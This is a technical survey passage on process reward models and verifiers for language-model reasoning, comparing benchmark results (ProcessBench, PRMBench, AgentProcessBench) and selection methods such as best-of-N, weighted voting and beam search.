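Fan and colleagues compared many checkers on ProcessBench in their September 2026 paper on TIPS, the method that trains a checker by rewarding its verdict on the final answer. The table gives F1 scores for some of these checkers. "Prompted" means the model had no special training as a checker.

| Checker | Source of training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
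|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, Math-Shepherd method | Sampled continuations | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| 7B model, PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Prompted | 52.1 | 70.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | Continuations and a stronger model | 83.1 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a stronger model | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
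| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompted | 85.3 | 82.9 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompted | 89.8 | 84.6 | 74.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | Final answers | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Fan and colleagues probably took their figures for o1-mini and the PRM800K model from Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead of running those checkers themselves, because the two sets of figures match to the decimal in every column. The top score and the newer commercial models' scores therefore probably come from different teams, two years apart.

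The comparison also leaves out many newer models, with no Gemini model and nothing as recent as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.4 appears only in an "Instruct" version, a name that usually means the model does not reason at length before answering. o1-mini does reason at length, which may explain why it came first despite dating from 2024. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that also reasons at length, scored 80.3 when prompted, slightly above both newer commercial models. But long reasoning isn't enough by itself, since the 4-billion-parameter version scored only 60.3 before its TIPS training.

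Training labels can matter a lot. Of the two 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained on human labels scored almost twice as high overall as the one trained by the Math-Shepherd method, and nearly six times as high on Omni-MATH. Their training problems and solutions also differ, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

### Easy and olympiad problems

Every checker in the table except the prompted Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. The drop was about 11 points for o1-mini, about 21 for GPT-5.4-Instruct and about 55 for the Math-Shepherd model.

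Zheng and colleagues' separate accuracies for faulty and sound traces show that missed errors account for most of the decline. Between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.8% on faulty traces and from 97.9% to 91.7% on sound ones. The accuracy of the model trained on PRM800K fell from 53.1% to 29.8% on faulty traces and from 95.3% to 86.3% on sound ones.

Harder problems produce longer solutions, so a checker has more steps to examine. Faulty solutions average 8.6 steps on Omni-MATH and 5.3 on GSM8K. Zheng and colleagues also blame Monte Carlo labels, which are less reliable on hard problems because a generator more often reaches the right answer despite a mistake.

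A badly chosen cut-off explains little of the decline. Two of the reward models, from the company Skywork, give each step a number, and Zheng and colleagues used GSM8K to choose the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. When they chose the best cut-off for each part separately, the larger model's score rose only from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH.

Sampling several critiques and taking the most common verdict can greatly improve a checker's score. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, averaged 49.1 with one greedy critique and 71.5 with a vote over eight sampled ones. But voting lowered Llama-3-70B's average from 36.7 to 29.1. On MATH, the share of error-free traces it accepted rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, but the share of errors it located fell from 21.9% to 13.0%. This is probably because critiques that find an error often disagree about where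 it is, while those that find none all give the same verdict.

### Noticing an error too late

A checker can detect that a solution contains an error but misidentify the step where it occurs. In the sprint problem, suppose it accepts "3 × 60 = 180 metres a week" but flags the next line, "180 × 3 = 540 metres a week", because the two contradict each other. This places the error one step late, and ProcessBench counts it as a failure.

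Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, propose a way to trace such errors back to their source. Their method, PRO, prompts a language model to test each step twice. The first test, $I_i$, is 1 if step $i$ follows from the problem and the steps already accepted. The second, $O_i$, is 1 if the step is a valid basis for the next one. A checker that uses only the first test stops at

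$$\tau_{\text{seq}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0\},$$

while one that uses both stops at

$$\tau_{\text{exp}} = \min\{i : I_i = 0 \ \text{or}\ O_i = 0\},$$

which can't come later. In the sprint example, the first line passes the first test but fails the second, so the checker stops one step sooner. PRO then divides suspicious pairs of steps into smaller ones and tests them again. If the problem remains, it compares several candidate steps to decide which one introduced the error.

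Wang and colleagues prove that tests of the first kind can't always find $\tau_{\text{exp}}$. A perfect checker could still find the first invalid step without reading ahead, because that step by definition doesn't follow from the text before it. Reading ahead helps real checkers because they overlook things. But it requires the next step, so it suits finished solutions better than decoding methods like GRACE, which must judge a step before the next one exists.

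### Planted errors

ProcessBench contains whatever errors its twelve generators happened to make. To test checkers more systematically, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K with particular kinds of flaw, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and rules that apply only in another field. The set also contains alternative correct solutions, which a checker should accept. It has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels in total. Volunteers read a tenth of the problems and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

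The score combines the F1 for wrong steps with the F1 for right ones, and random guessing scores 50. People scored 83.8. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini tied for the highest score among models, 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only 394 of the problems. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model scored 68.2. Math-Shepherd scored 47.0, below chance.

Several checkers approved far too many wrong steps. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B, trained on Monte Carlo labels, accepted 95.0% of the correct steps but caught only 13.0% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of the correct steps and catching 58.2% of the wrong ones.

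Part of the gap between models and people arises because PRMBench counts redundant steps as flaws, even though they can be valid. The large Qwen model averaged 73.9 on the four kinds of unsound step but only 54.6 on redundancy and circular reasoning. A checker trained to judge validity isn't trained to reject a true but unnecessary line, so its low score there doesn't necessarily mean it fails to find errors.

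Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, as they were in the work on GRACE. PRMBench scores are low even so, but they come from models released in early 2025 or before, and they don't predict how well a checker chooses among complete solutions. When Song and colleagues used seven reward models to pick the best of eight solutions on two maths sets, average accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1% and had almost no relation to the PRMBench scores. Math-Shepherd did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

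### Long traces

The solutions in ProcessBench usually have fewer than ten steps, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of words, try several approaches and revise its work. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called DeltaBench from 1,236 of these longer reasoning traces. QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote the traces, which average 4,418 tokens and cover maths, programming, science and general reasoning.

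Labelling every line would have taken too long, so GPT-4 grouped the lines into sections, about 16 per trace, each covering one subtask. Graduates in the relevant subjects marked the sections that contained errors. A checker had to find every section with an error, not just the first.

The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 of 40.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 29.2%. It found about 30% of the faulty sections, and about 35% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Reasoning models had no advantage, and o1-preview scored below GPT-4o-mini. This conflicts with ProcessBench, where o1-mini scored far higher than GPT-4o. The tests differ in subject, length and scoring, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

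These models are now old. The more recent *ReasoningLens* (2026) introduces a new test of long traces. GPT-5.4 filtered out traces that already contained errors, then planted new errors in the rest. Planting errors gives control over how often each kind appears, which is very uneven in natural traces. But if GPT-5.4 missed an existing error, a checker that correctly flagged it would lose points.

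### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a company's booking system. Some of its steps may be impossible to undo, such as sending a wrong email. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests checkers on agents' steps. It contains 8,509 steps, labeled by experts, from 1,000 runs by five models, including GPT-5. The tasks cover question answering, web research, calls to software functions and long customer-service conversations.

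Two people labelled each step of a run as correct and useful (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong or harmful (−1). After a mistake, every step that depended on it also counted as −1 until the agent corrected the mistake or moved to an unrelated subtask. The two people agreed on 89.1% of the steps, but they could see labels from three language models, which may have influenced them. A second group labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of the steps.

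First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the checker and the experts place the first −1 at the same step, or both find none. A checker that never marks an error gets credit for every error-free run, which it would not under ProcessBench's F1. The TIPS paper reports averages between 41.5% and 49.1%, for only three small models, before and after training. Among the 20 prompted models in the original study, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning scored highest, at 65.8%. GPT-5.2 reached 57.5% with extended reasoning and 61.1% in its chat version. The open models ranged from 37.5% to 52.0%.

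Gemini correctly labelled 81.6% of individual steps, so finding the first mistake was considerably harder than labelling steps in general. An early error makes many later steps wrong too, and a checker can label those correctly without finding the first error. Both the strongest commercial model and the strongest open one labelled too many steps as correct. They had the most difficulty with neutral steps, because a search that looks pointless may turn out to be useful later.

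A program can score well at locating errors without any skill at checking, so a checker's score needs to be compared with simple guessing. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers agents doing scientific research, 68.1% of the first errors occurred at the first tool call. A program that always blamed that step would therefore locate the first error in 68.1% of the faulty runs without reading them. This pattern may be partly an artefact of how the agents were set up.

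### Checking one's own work

The same network can write a solution and then check it under a different prompt, but two papers from 2023 cast doubt on how well this works. Huang and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggle to find and correct their reasoning errors without outside feedback. *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* treats finding errors and correcting them as separate tasks. On that view, finding the error is the main obstacle, and a separate checker could do that for the generator.

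Results from DeltaBench (He et al., 2025) give this view some support. DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse at critiquing its own traces than those of other reasoning models. It may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes, but its mistakes may also be harder for any checker to spot.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Models wrote their reasoning as a series of distinct thoughts, then looked for the first mistake in traces that had failed. Larger models' choices clustered around the labelled position of that mistake. Smaller models more often chose a later thought, which left the original mistake in the prefix when they tried again from there. However, three other language models, not people, chose the labelled position, and when they disagreed, the earliest of their choices was used.

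Neither study shows whether a separate checker would do better on the same traces. DeepSeek-R1 received different traces in the two conditions, and the 2026 experiment treats the outside models' verdict as correct.

Using a different model doesn't guarantee an independent check. Suppose a generator and a checker each misread "a week" in one solution out of ten. Both will misread it in one solution out of a hundred if their errors are unrelated, but this could rise to one in ten if they learned the same habit from similar training text. The checker would then catch none of these errors. ProcessBench averages can't show this overlap because they pool solutions from all twelve generators.

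The same problem affects studies that use one model to validate another. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located errors in failed traces. A second OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, confirmed 42 of 48 sampled positions but judged only 33 of the 42 proposed repairs accurate. No person checked the sample, so a mistake made by both models would count as agreement. The audit also covers only positions Astra had flagged, so it can't show how many errors Astra missed.

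Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, argue that self-critique is not independent verification. They cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. They put more trust in proof checkers, executable tests and physical experiments, which are available only for some tasks.

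### Weaker checkers of stronger generators

A checker doesn't have to be better at solving problems than the model it checks. Fan and colleagues compared models' skill at solving problems with their skill at finding errors, as measured by ProcessBench. The 4-billion-parameter TIPS model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 80.3, although the larger model solved more problems from two mathematics competitions (86.7% against 80.8% on AIME 2026, and 74.2% against 54.6% on HMMT).

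This doesn't show that the small model could find the larger one's mistakes. The traces in ProcessBench come from models released in 2024 or earlier, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and a recent 4-billion-parameter model may well be better at maths than many of them. A direct test would give the small checker faulty traces from the stronger solver, on problems the checker can't solve.

AgentProcessBench comes closer to that situation because it includes runs by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The small Qwen models did poorly there, and TIPS training raised the best of them to only 49.1%. But these averages also include runs by weaker agents, so we can't tell from them how much of the difficulty is due to the generator's strength and how much to the tasks.

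## Filtering finished solutions

A checker that misses many errors can still improve answers when it chooses among complete solutions, because it only needs to score a correct solution above the wrong ones, not locate their mistakes.

### Picking one solution or weighting a vote

In best-of-N, the generator samples $N$ complete solutions to a problem, the checker scores each one, and a program returns the solution with the highest score. In checker-weighted voting, the program instead adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. If solution $i$ has answer $a_i$ and score $f_i$, the rule is

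$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\, f_i.$$

Self-consistency is the special case in which every score is 1.

The two rules can disagree with each other and with a plain vote. Suppose, with invented scores, that a generator writes five solutions to the sprint problem:

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
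| 1,260 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Plain voting and best-of-N both return 1,260, while weighted voting returns the correct answer, 540. One overrated solution is enough to make best-of-N return a wrong answer, but in a weighted vote its score would have to exceed the combined scores of all the solutions with the right answer.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but a weighted vote also depends on their size. Taking the square root of every score keeps the order but changes the totals to 1.73 for 540 and 1.84 for 1,260, so the weighted vote now returns 1,260. Weighted voting, like plain voting, requires answers that a program can match.

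### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model scores each step, so the program must first reduce these scores to one number per solution. It can take the lowest score, the product of all the scores or the last score. For three invented four-step solutions, each rule has a different winner:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
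| B | 0.99, 0.60, 0.99, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.95, 0.30, 0.80, 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

The minimum picks A, the product picks B and the last score picks C.

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which they define as the probability that every step is correct. This works if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps were. However, the product penalises long solutions. Four steps scored at 0.95 give 0.81, while ten give 0.60. The minimum is less sensitive to length, but a single misjudged step can determine the whole solution's score.

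Using the last score makes sense if every score covers the whole prefix. In the sprint trace, where the generator corrected its own mistake, the scores after the three steps were 0.300, 0.375 and 0.975. Their product is only 0.11, although the generator had almost certainly solved the problem by the last step. The minimum has the same fault, since it stays low even when a later step repairs the mistake.

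### When filtering helps

Suppose that a share $p$ of the generator's solutions is correct, and that the checker accepts a share $u$ of the correct ones and a share $v$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,u}{p\,u + (1-p)\,v}.$$

Filtering multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by $u/v$, whatever the odds were before. With $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.1$, the odds increase ninefold, and accepted solutions are correct 90% of the time at $p = 0.5$, 50% at $p = 0.1$ and 16% at $p = 0.02$. On problems that the generator rarely solves, most accepted solutions can therefore still be wrong.

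These figures are for a single accepted solution picked at random. A vote among the accepted solutions can do much better. At $p = 0.1$, the checker accepts on average nine correct and nine wrong solutions out of 100. The correct answer wins the vote easily if the nine wrong solutions all give different answers, but the vote is a tie if they all give the same wrong answer.

The main danger is therefore a mistake that the generator and checker share. If 30% of the generator's solutions to the sprint problem end in 540, the right answer, and 40% end in 1,260, the acceptance rates above leave 27 correct solutions for every 4 that end in 1,260. But if the checker misreads the question as the generator does and accepts 80% of the solutions ending in 1,260, the accepted solutions with that answer outnumber the correct ones 32 to 27. Sampling more solutions then makes 1,260 more likely to come out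 ahead.

A filter also needs at least one correct solution to choose from. If each solution has a 2% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 15% with 8 solutions and 87% with 100.

### Trained verifiers and weighted votes

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and used it to test best-of-N. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each and labelled every solution as correct or incorrect by its final answer. They trained a separate model, the verifier, to predict this label after every token. At test time, they used the verifier to rank 100 new solutions to each problem and kept the top one.

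A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. However, if compute per token grows in proportion to model size, writing 100 solutions with the small model at answer time takes about 3.4 times as much compute as writing one with the large model, and the verifier still has to read them all.

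With few training problems, the verifier gave no benefit, probably because it memorised the right answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. The generator's training also had to end early, because after the first few passes through the data its solutions became less varied and fewer problems had a correct solution among 100 attempts. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse clues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

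A year later, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, tested weighted voting with DeBERTa-v3-large, a small model that reads text, as the checker. They sampled 20 solutions from each of five prompts with different worked examples, which makes the solutions more varied. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K for three OpenAI generators, with each rule applied to the same 100 solutions.

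| Generator | Plain voting | Best-of-100 | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

With the strongest generator, picking the solution the checker rated highest (best-of-N) scored 14 points lower than plain voting, but using the same ratings in the vote raised its score by 2.3 points. When most solutions already agree on the right answer, best-of-N does not use that agreement and relies on a single rating.

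On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, voting with code-davinci-002 reached 43.8% and best-of-100 reached 95.9%. The checker had trained on solutions to 1,000 questions from this task, so it may have learned to solve the puzzles itself.

Li and colleagues then added step labels. In a solution with a wrong answer, they marked a step and everything after it as wrong if no equivalent step appeared in any solution with the right answer. The labels had little effect on accuracy. Across three generators and two tasks, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.3 points in five cases and fell by 0.8 points in the sixth, code-davinci-002 on GSM8K.

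The step labels had a clearer effect on which solutions the checker preferred. Human readers found unnecessary steps in 40% of randomly chosen solutions with correct answers, 31% of those the ordinary checker ranked first and 20% of those the step-aware checker ranked first. They found no wrong steps, but the sample contained only questions that all three selection methods had answered correctly, so it probably favoured easy ones.

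### Why two comparisons of outcome and process checkers disagree

Uesato and colleagues evaluated both the final answers and the steps. They used weighted voting to choose an answer, then returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it. This lowered the rate of wrong answers by about one percentage point compared with best-of-N. The table shows results for 96 samples per problem from a generator trained on human solutions. The ranges in brackets again reflect disagreement between graders.

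| Selection rule | Wrong final answers (%) | Trace error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |

Each checker reduced both kinds of error, and the differences between the two are too small to rank them. Some of the improvement in trace error probably comes from the second stage of selection, where the checker picks the solution it rates soundest among those with the winning answer. Plain voting picks one of these at random.

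The outcome model was much less effective at finding sound reasoning when the generator had learned only from final answers. Trace error was then 12.4%, although only 16.6% of the answers were wrong. The outcome model had trained on that generator's solutions, so flawed reasoning was labeled correct whenever it led to the right number.

A checker's score can also determine when to give no answer. With the process model, declining to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest scores reduced the share of wrong answers among the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining half reduced it to 1.5%.

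Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision worked clearly better than outcome supervision. They sampled 1,860 solutions per problem from a generator based on GPT-4 and tested best-of-N on 500 MATH problems. Their process model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome model was only slightly better than majority voting, and the process model's lead over both grew with $N$. Weighted voting with the process model did not noticeably improve on best-of-N.

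The two large checkers had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large process model to supply labels, which made it practical to train three kinds of checker on identical solutions. The first was trained on a label for every step, the second on the large model's label for the whole solution, and the third on whether the final answer matched the reference. In best-of-500 selection, the checker trained on step labels performed best at every size of training set. The large model's whole-solution labels were more useful than the final-answer labels because they could mark a solution as wrong when it reached the right answer through a mistake.

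They also tested the large checkers on 234 questions from exams too recent to appear in the models' training data. With 100 solutions per question, the process model selected a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for voting. The outcome model beat voting on the AMC maths competitions but did worse on calculus, chemistry and physics, though the tests in those three subjects had just 45 to 60 questions each.

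The disagreement with Uesato and colleagues most likely comes from the amount of step supervision. They had so few step labels that they started their process model from the trained outcome model, whereas PRM800K covers almost 50 times as many solutions as their labels did. Their experiment therefore measured how much a few step labels add to an outcome model. In the controlled comparison, too, a little step supervision and a lot of outcome supervision produced similar results.

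MATH's harder problems probably mattered as well. Most of the generator's solutions to them contain an error, so a checker learns little from the fact that another solution failed and much more from the location of the error. Weighted voting may also have hidden differences between Uesato and colleagues' checkers, because the votes can compensate for an inaccurate score.

### Best-of-8 with recent checkers

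In their 2026 work on TIPS, Fan and colleagues compared methods for choosing among eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The oracle picks a correct answer whenever one of the eight solutions contains it, so no selection method can score higher. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
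| Majority voting | 93.8 | 80.1 | 45.9 | 67.8 |
| Implicit rewards, trained on final answers | 94.2 | 81.8 | 46.2 | 68.8 |
| SCAN, trained on sampled continuations | 94.8 | 82.1 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | 95.0 | 87.5 | 56.2 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 95.5 | 87.4 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| Oracle | 97.2 | 89.0 | 62.7 | 78.1 |

TIPS closed about half the gap between majority voting and the oracle. It first discards solutions whose final answer it classifies as wrong, then picks the remaining solution with the highest average step score. Three other checkers trained only on final answers, not shown in the table, averaged between 65.9% and 67.4%, which was worse than majority voting.

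Surprisingly, skill at finding errors was only weakly related to skill at selecting solutions. TIPS training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score by about 25 points but improved its selection by only half a point. SCAN scored 61.7 on ProcessBench, slightly more than the prompted model, but was 3.6 points worse at selection. PRMBench scores had also been only weakly related to best-of-8 accuracy.

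Best-of-N is a biased test of a process checker because it counts only final answers. A checker gets full credit for choosing the sprint solution that reaches 540 despite the false line "180 metres a week". A stricter checker that rejects this solution for its first line gains nothing, and may choose one with a wrong answer instead. The test can therefore favour checkers that judge the answer and overlook the steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, warn, conversely, that accuracy on benchmarks for judging solutions may not predict best-of-N results, and recommend testing a checker in its intended use.

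Qwen3-4B-Thinking is also newer than the generator and reasons at length, so it may be better at maths. Its critiques could then succeed by solving the problem again and comparing the answers. Fan and colleagues' comparison does not include the checker's own accuracy on these five sets, so it is unclear whether asking the checker for the answer directly would work better.

### Selecting too hard

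Drawing more samples gives the generator more chances to produce a correct solution, but it also produces more wrong solutions that the checker overrates. Best-of-N favors these solutions because it always picks the one with the highest score. When stronger selection raises the score without making the solutions more correct, this is called over-optimization.

In an invented example, 5% of a generator's solutions are correct, and one in a thousand is wrong but gets a higher score than any correct solution. The checker ranks the correct solutions above all the other wrong ones. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the sample contains a correct solution and none of the misleading ones, which has the probability

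$$0.999^N - 0.949^N.$$

This is 40% for 10 samples and 90% for 100, but it falls to 67% for 400 and 4% for 3,200.

Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder version of this decline. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. They suggested that the search was finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote worked better than taking the top one. Voting worked best among the top three to five solutions out of 100, and among about the top 30 out of 3,200. Voting would help in the invented example because 3,200 samples contain about three misleading solutions and 160 correct ones, so the correct ones would win a vote among the top 30.

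The sample size at which selection becomes harmful depends on the checker. Lightman and colleagues' process model was still increasing its lead at sample sizes where the older verifier's performance had begun to decline.

### Scores as probabilities

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that process reward models' scores tend to be too high when read as probabilities of success. They compared the score for each partial solution with the share of sampled continuations that reached the right answer. The overestimates were largest for weak generators and hard problems, and some partial solutions with scores close to 1 almost never led to a correct answer.

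Such a checker may still be right about the steps. But the chance of success also depends on which generator continues the solution, and the checker's input doesn't include this, so scores trained to measure validity will often overestimate that chance.

Best-of-N doesn't need calibrated scores, meaning scores that match the actual success rates, because it uses only their order. Calibration matters when a program uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for at least one success with probability $C$ is

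$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For a 95% chance, that means 5 samples if $p$ is 0.5 and 29 if $p$ is 0.1. A program that estimates 0.5 when the true figure is 0.1 will take 5 samples and have only a 41% chance of getting a correct one. Even with enough samples, the checker still has to recognise the correct solution.

Park and colleagues retrained the checker's output layer on measured success rates, so that it predicts a range instead of a single number. The program can then use a cautious estimate, such as a value that the true success rate should exceed nine times out of ten. They report that using this estimate to choose the number of samples reduced computation while maintaining accuracy.

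### Checking or sampling more

A fair comparison between checking and voting gives both the same amount of computation. If writing a solution costs $c_s$ and checking it costs $c_v$, the budget for $N$ checked solutions pays for

$$N\left(1 + \frac{c_v}{c_s}\right)$$

unchecked ones. A checker that returns only a score reads each solution in one pass, so it adds relatively little if it is smaller than the generator. Written critiques are much more expensive.

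In the TIPS experiments, the standard Qwen3-4B model wrote about 1,829 tokens per critique. If a solution from the 7-billion-parameter generator takes 500 tokens and the computation per token is proportional to model size, a critique takes about twice as much computation as a solution. Generating and checking eight solutions then takes about as much computation as generating 25 without checking them. Fan and colleagues compared their checkers only with a vote over eight solutions, so their comparison shows which method makes better use of the same solutions but doesn't show which is better for the same amount of computation.

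More votes might not have closed the gap. Li and colleagues found that sampling more than about 50 solutions on GSM8K brought only marginal gains. With a small budget, it therefore often makes sense to sample more solutions first and add critiques once extra votes no longer change the result.

Liu and colleagues suggest combining checks that need little compute with checks that need more when a system has to handle many questions. A program could, for example, take a vote among the solutions and request critiques only where they disagree. This would save most of the compute on easy problems, but a mistake that all the solutions share would never reach the checker.

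## Steering the reasoning while it is written

Choosing among finished solutions fails when none of them is correct. A checker that scores prefixes can influence what the generator writes next, which may lead to a correct solution even on problems where complete samples almost always fail. GRACE does this with a single prefix, adding the best candidate step and discarding the others. Most later methods keep several prefixes at once and differ mainly in which ones they discard.

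### Beam search, tree search and particle methods

Step-level beam search keeps $N$ prefixes. The generator writes $K$ candidate next steps for each, and the checker scores all $N \times K$ longer prefixes. The search keeps the $N$ with the highest scores and permanently discards the rest.

Suppose $N$ and $K$ are both 2 and the search on the sprint problem has kept two sound prefixes. The scores are invented.

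| Prefix so far | Candidate next step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 60 = 180 metres each time he goes out. | A week has 7 days. | 0.85 |
| 3 × 60 = 180 metres each time he goes out. | 180 × 3 = 540 metres a week. | 0.80 |
| 3 × 3 = 9 sprints a week. | 9 × 60 = 540 metres a week. | 0.75 |
| 3 × 3 = 9 sprints a week. | 9 × 7 = 63 sprints. | 0.10 |

Both remaining candidates extend the first prefix. The search has dropped the approach of counting the week's sprints, although one candidate using that approach had already reached the right answer.

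Tree search keeps every prefix it has visited, so it can return to one it had neglected. In its best-known form, Monte Carlo tree search, each round starts at the question and moves down the tree. At each branching point, the program follows the branch $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar v_i + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the average score found so far below that branch, $n_i$ is the number of visits to it, $n$ is the number of visits to the branching point and $k$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits. At the end of the path, the generator adds a new step, the checker scores it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

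Particle methods replace the cut-off in beam search with random sampling. Each of $N$ prefixes, called particles, receives one new step sampled from the generator. The program then draws $N$ prefixes in proportion to their weights, so a good prefix may appear several times and a poor one may disappear. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a second model estimates each prefix's chance of success, and the weight is the new estimate divided by the old one. Dividing avoids rewarding a prefix again for progress that counted in earlier rounds.

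With four particles, suppose one forecast rises from 0.3 to 0.6, another falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and two don't change, so the weights are 2, 0.5, 1 and 1. On average, the improved prefix gets 1.8 of the four places and the worsened one gets 0.4. Beam search with these forecasts would always drop the lowest-ranked prefixes.

In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, Yuxi Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) used the generator's own evaluation of its steps and added randomness to the selection. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that beam search worked better than best-of-N on harder problems and with small budgets, but worse on easier problems and with large budgets. This makes sense if steering mainly helps when complete samples rarely succeed, and if a long search gives the checker more chances to overrate a step.

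### How pruning compounds errors

A search that discards prefixes can lose a good solution at any step. If a checker wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, and the search drops every rejected prefix, a sound ten-step trace survives with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

For thirty steps, the probability is about 0.04.

Keeping more than one candidate for each step helps if the checker's errors on them are unrelated. With two sound candidates at every step, both would be rejected only 1% of the time, and the chance that a sound prefix survives ten steps would be about 0.90. But a checker that gives low scores to an unfamiliar method may reject every version of it, and then a second candidate doesn't help.

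Beam search drops a sound prefix as soon as $N$ others score higher, even though it has no fixed cut-off. A filter for finished solutions is applied only once, to the whole trace, so it can account for a later step that corrects an earlier one. A search can't do this if it has already dropped the prefix.

### Why the highest score misleads

Wrongly accepted steps cause a different problem, the over-optimization already seen in best-of-N. Suppose several candidates are equally good, and the checker's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest-scoring candidate is then likely to be one the checker overrated. On average, its score is too high by $0.56\sigma$ with two candidates, $1.16\sigma$ with five and $1.97\sigma$ with 25.

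Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, apply this argument to beam search. They trace it to work by Thrun and Schwartz (1993) on reinforcement learning, where taking the maximum of noisy estimates also biased the result upwards. Best-of-N is a beam search one level deep, and a deeper search repeats the selection at every level. They analyse the critical width, beyond which a wider search gives worse results.

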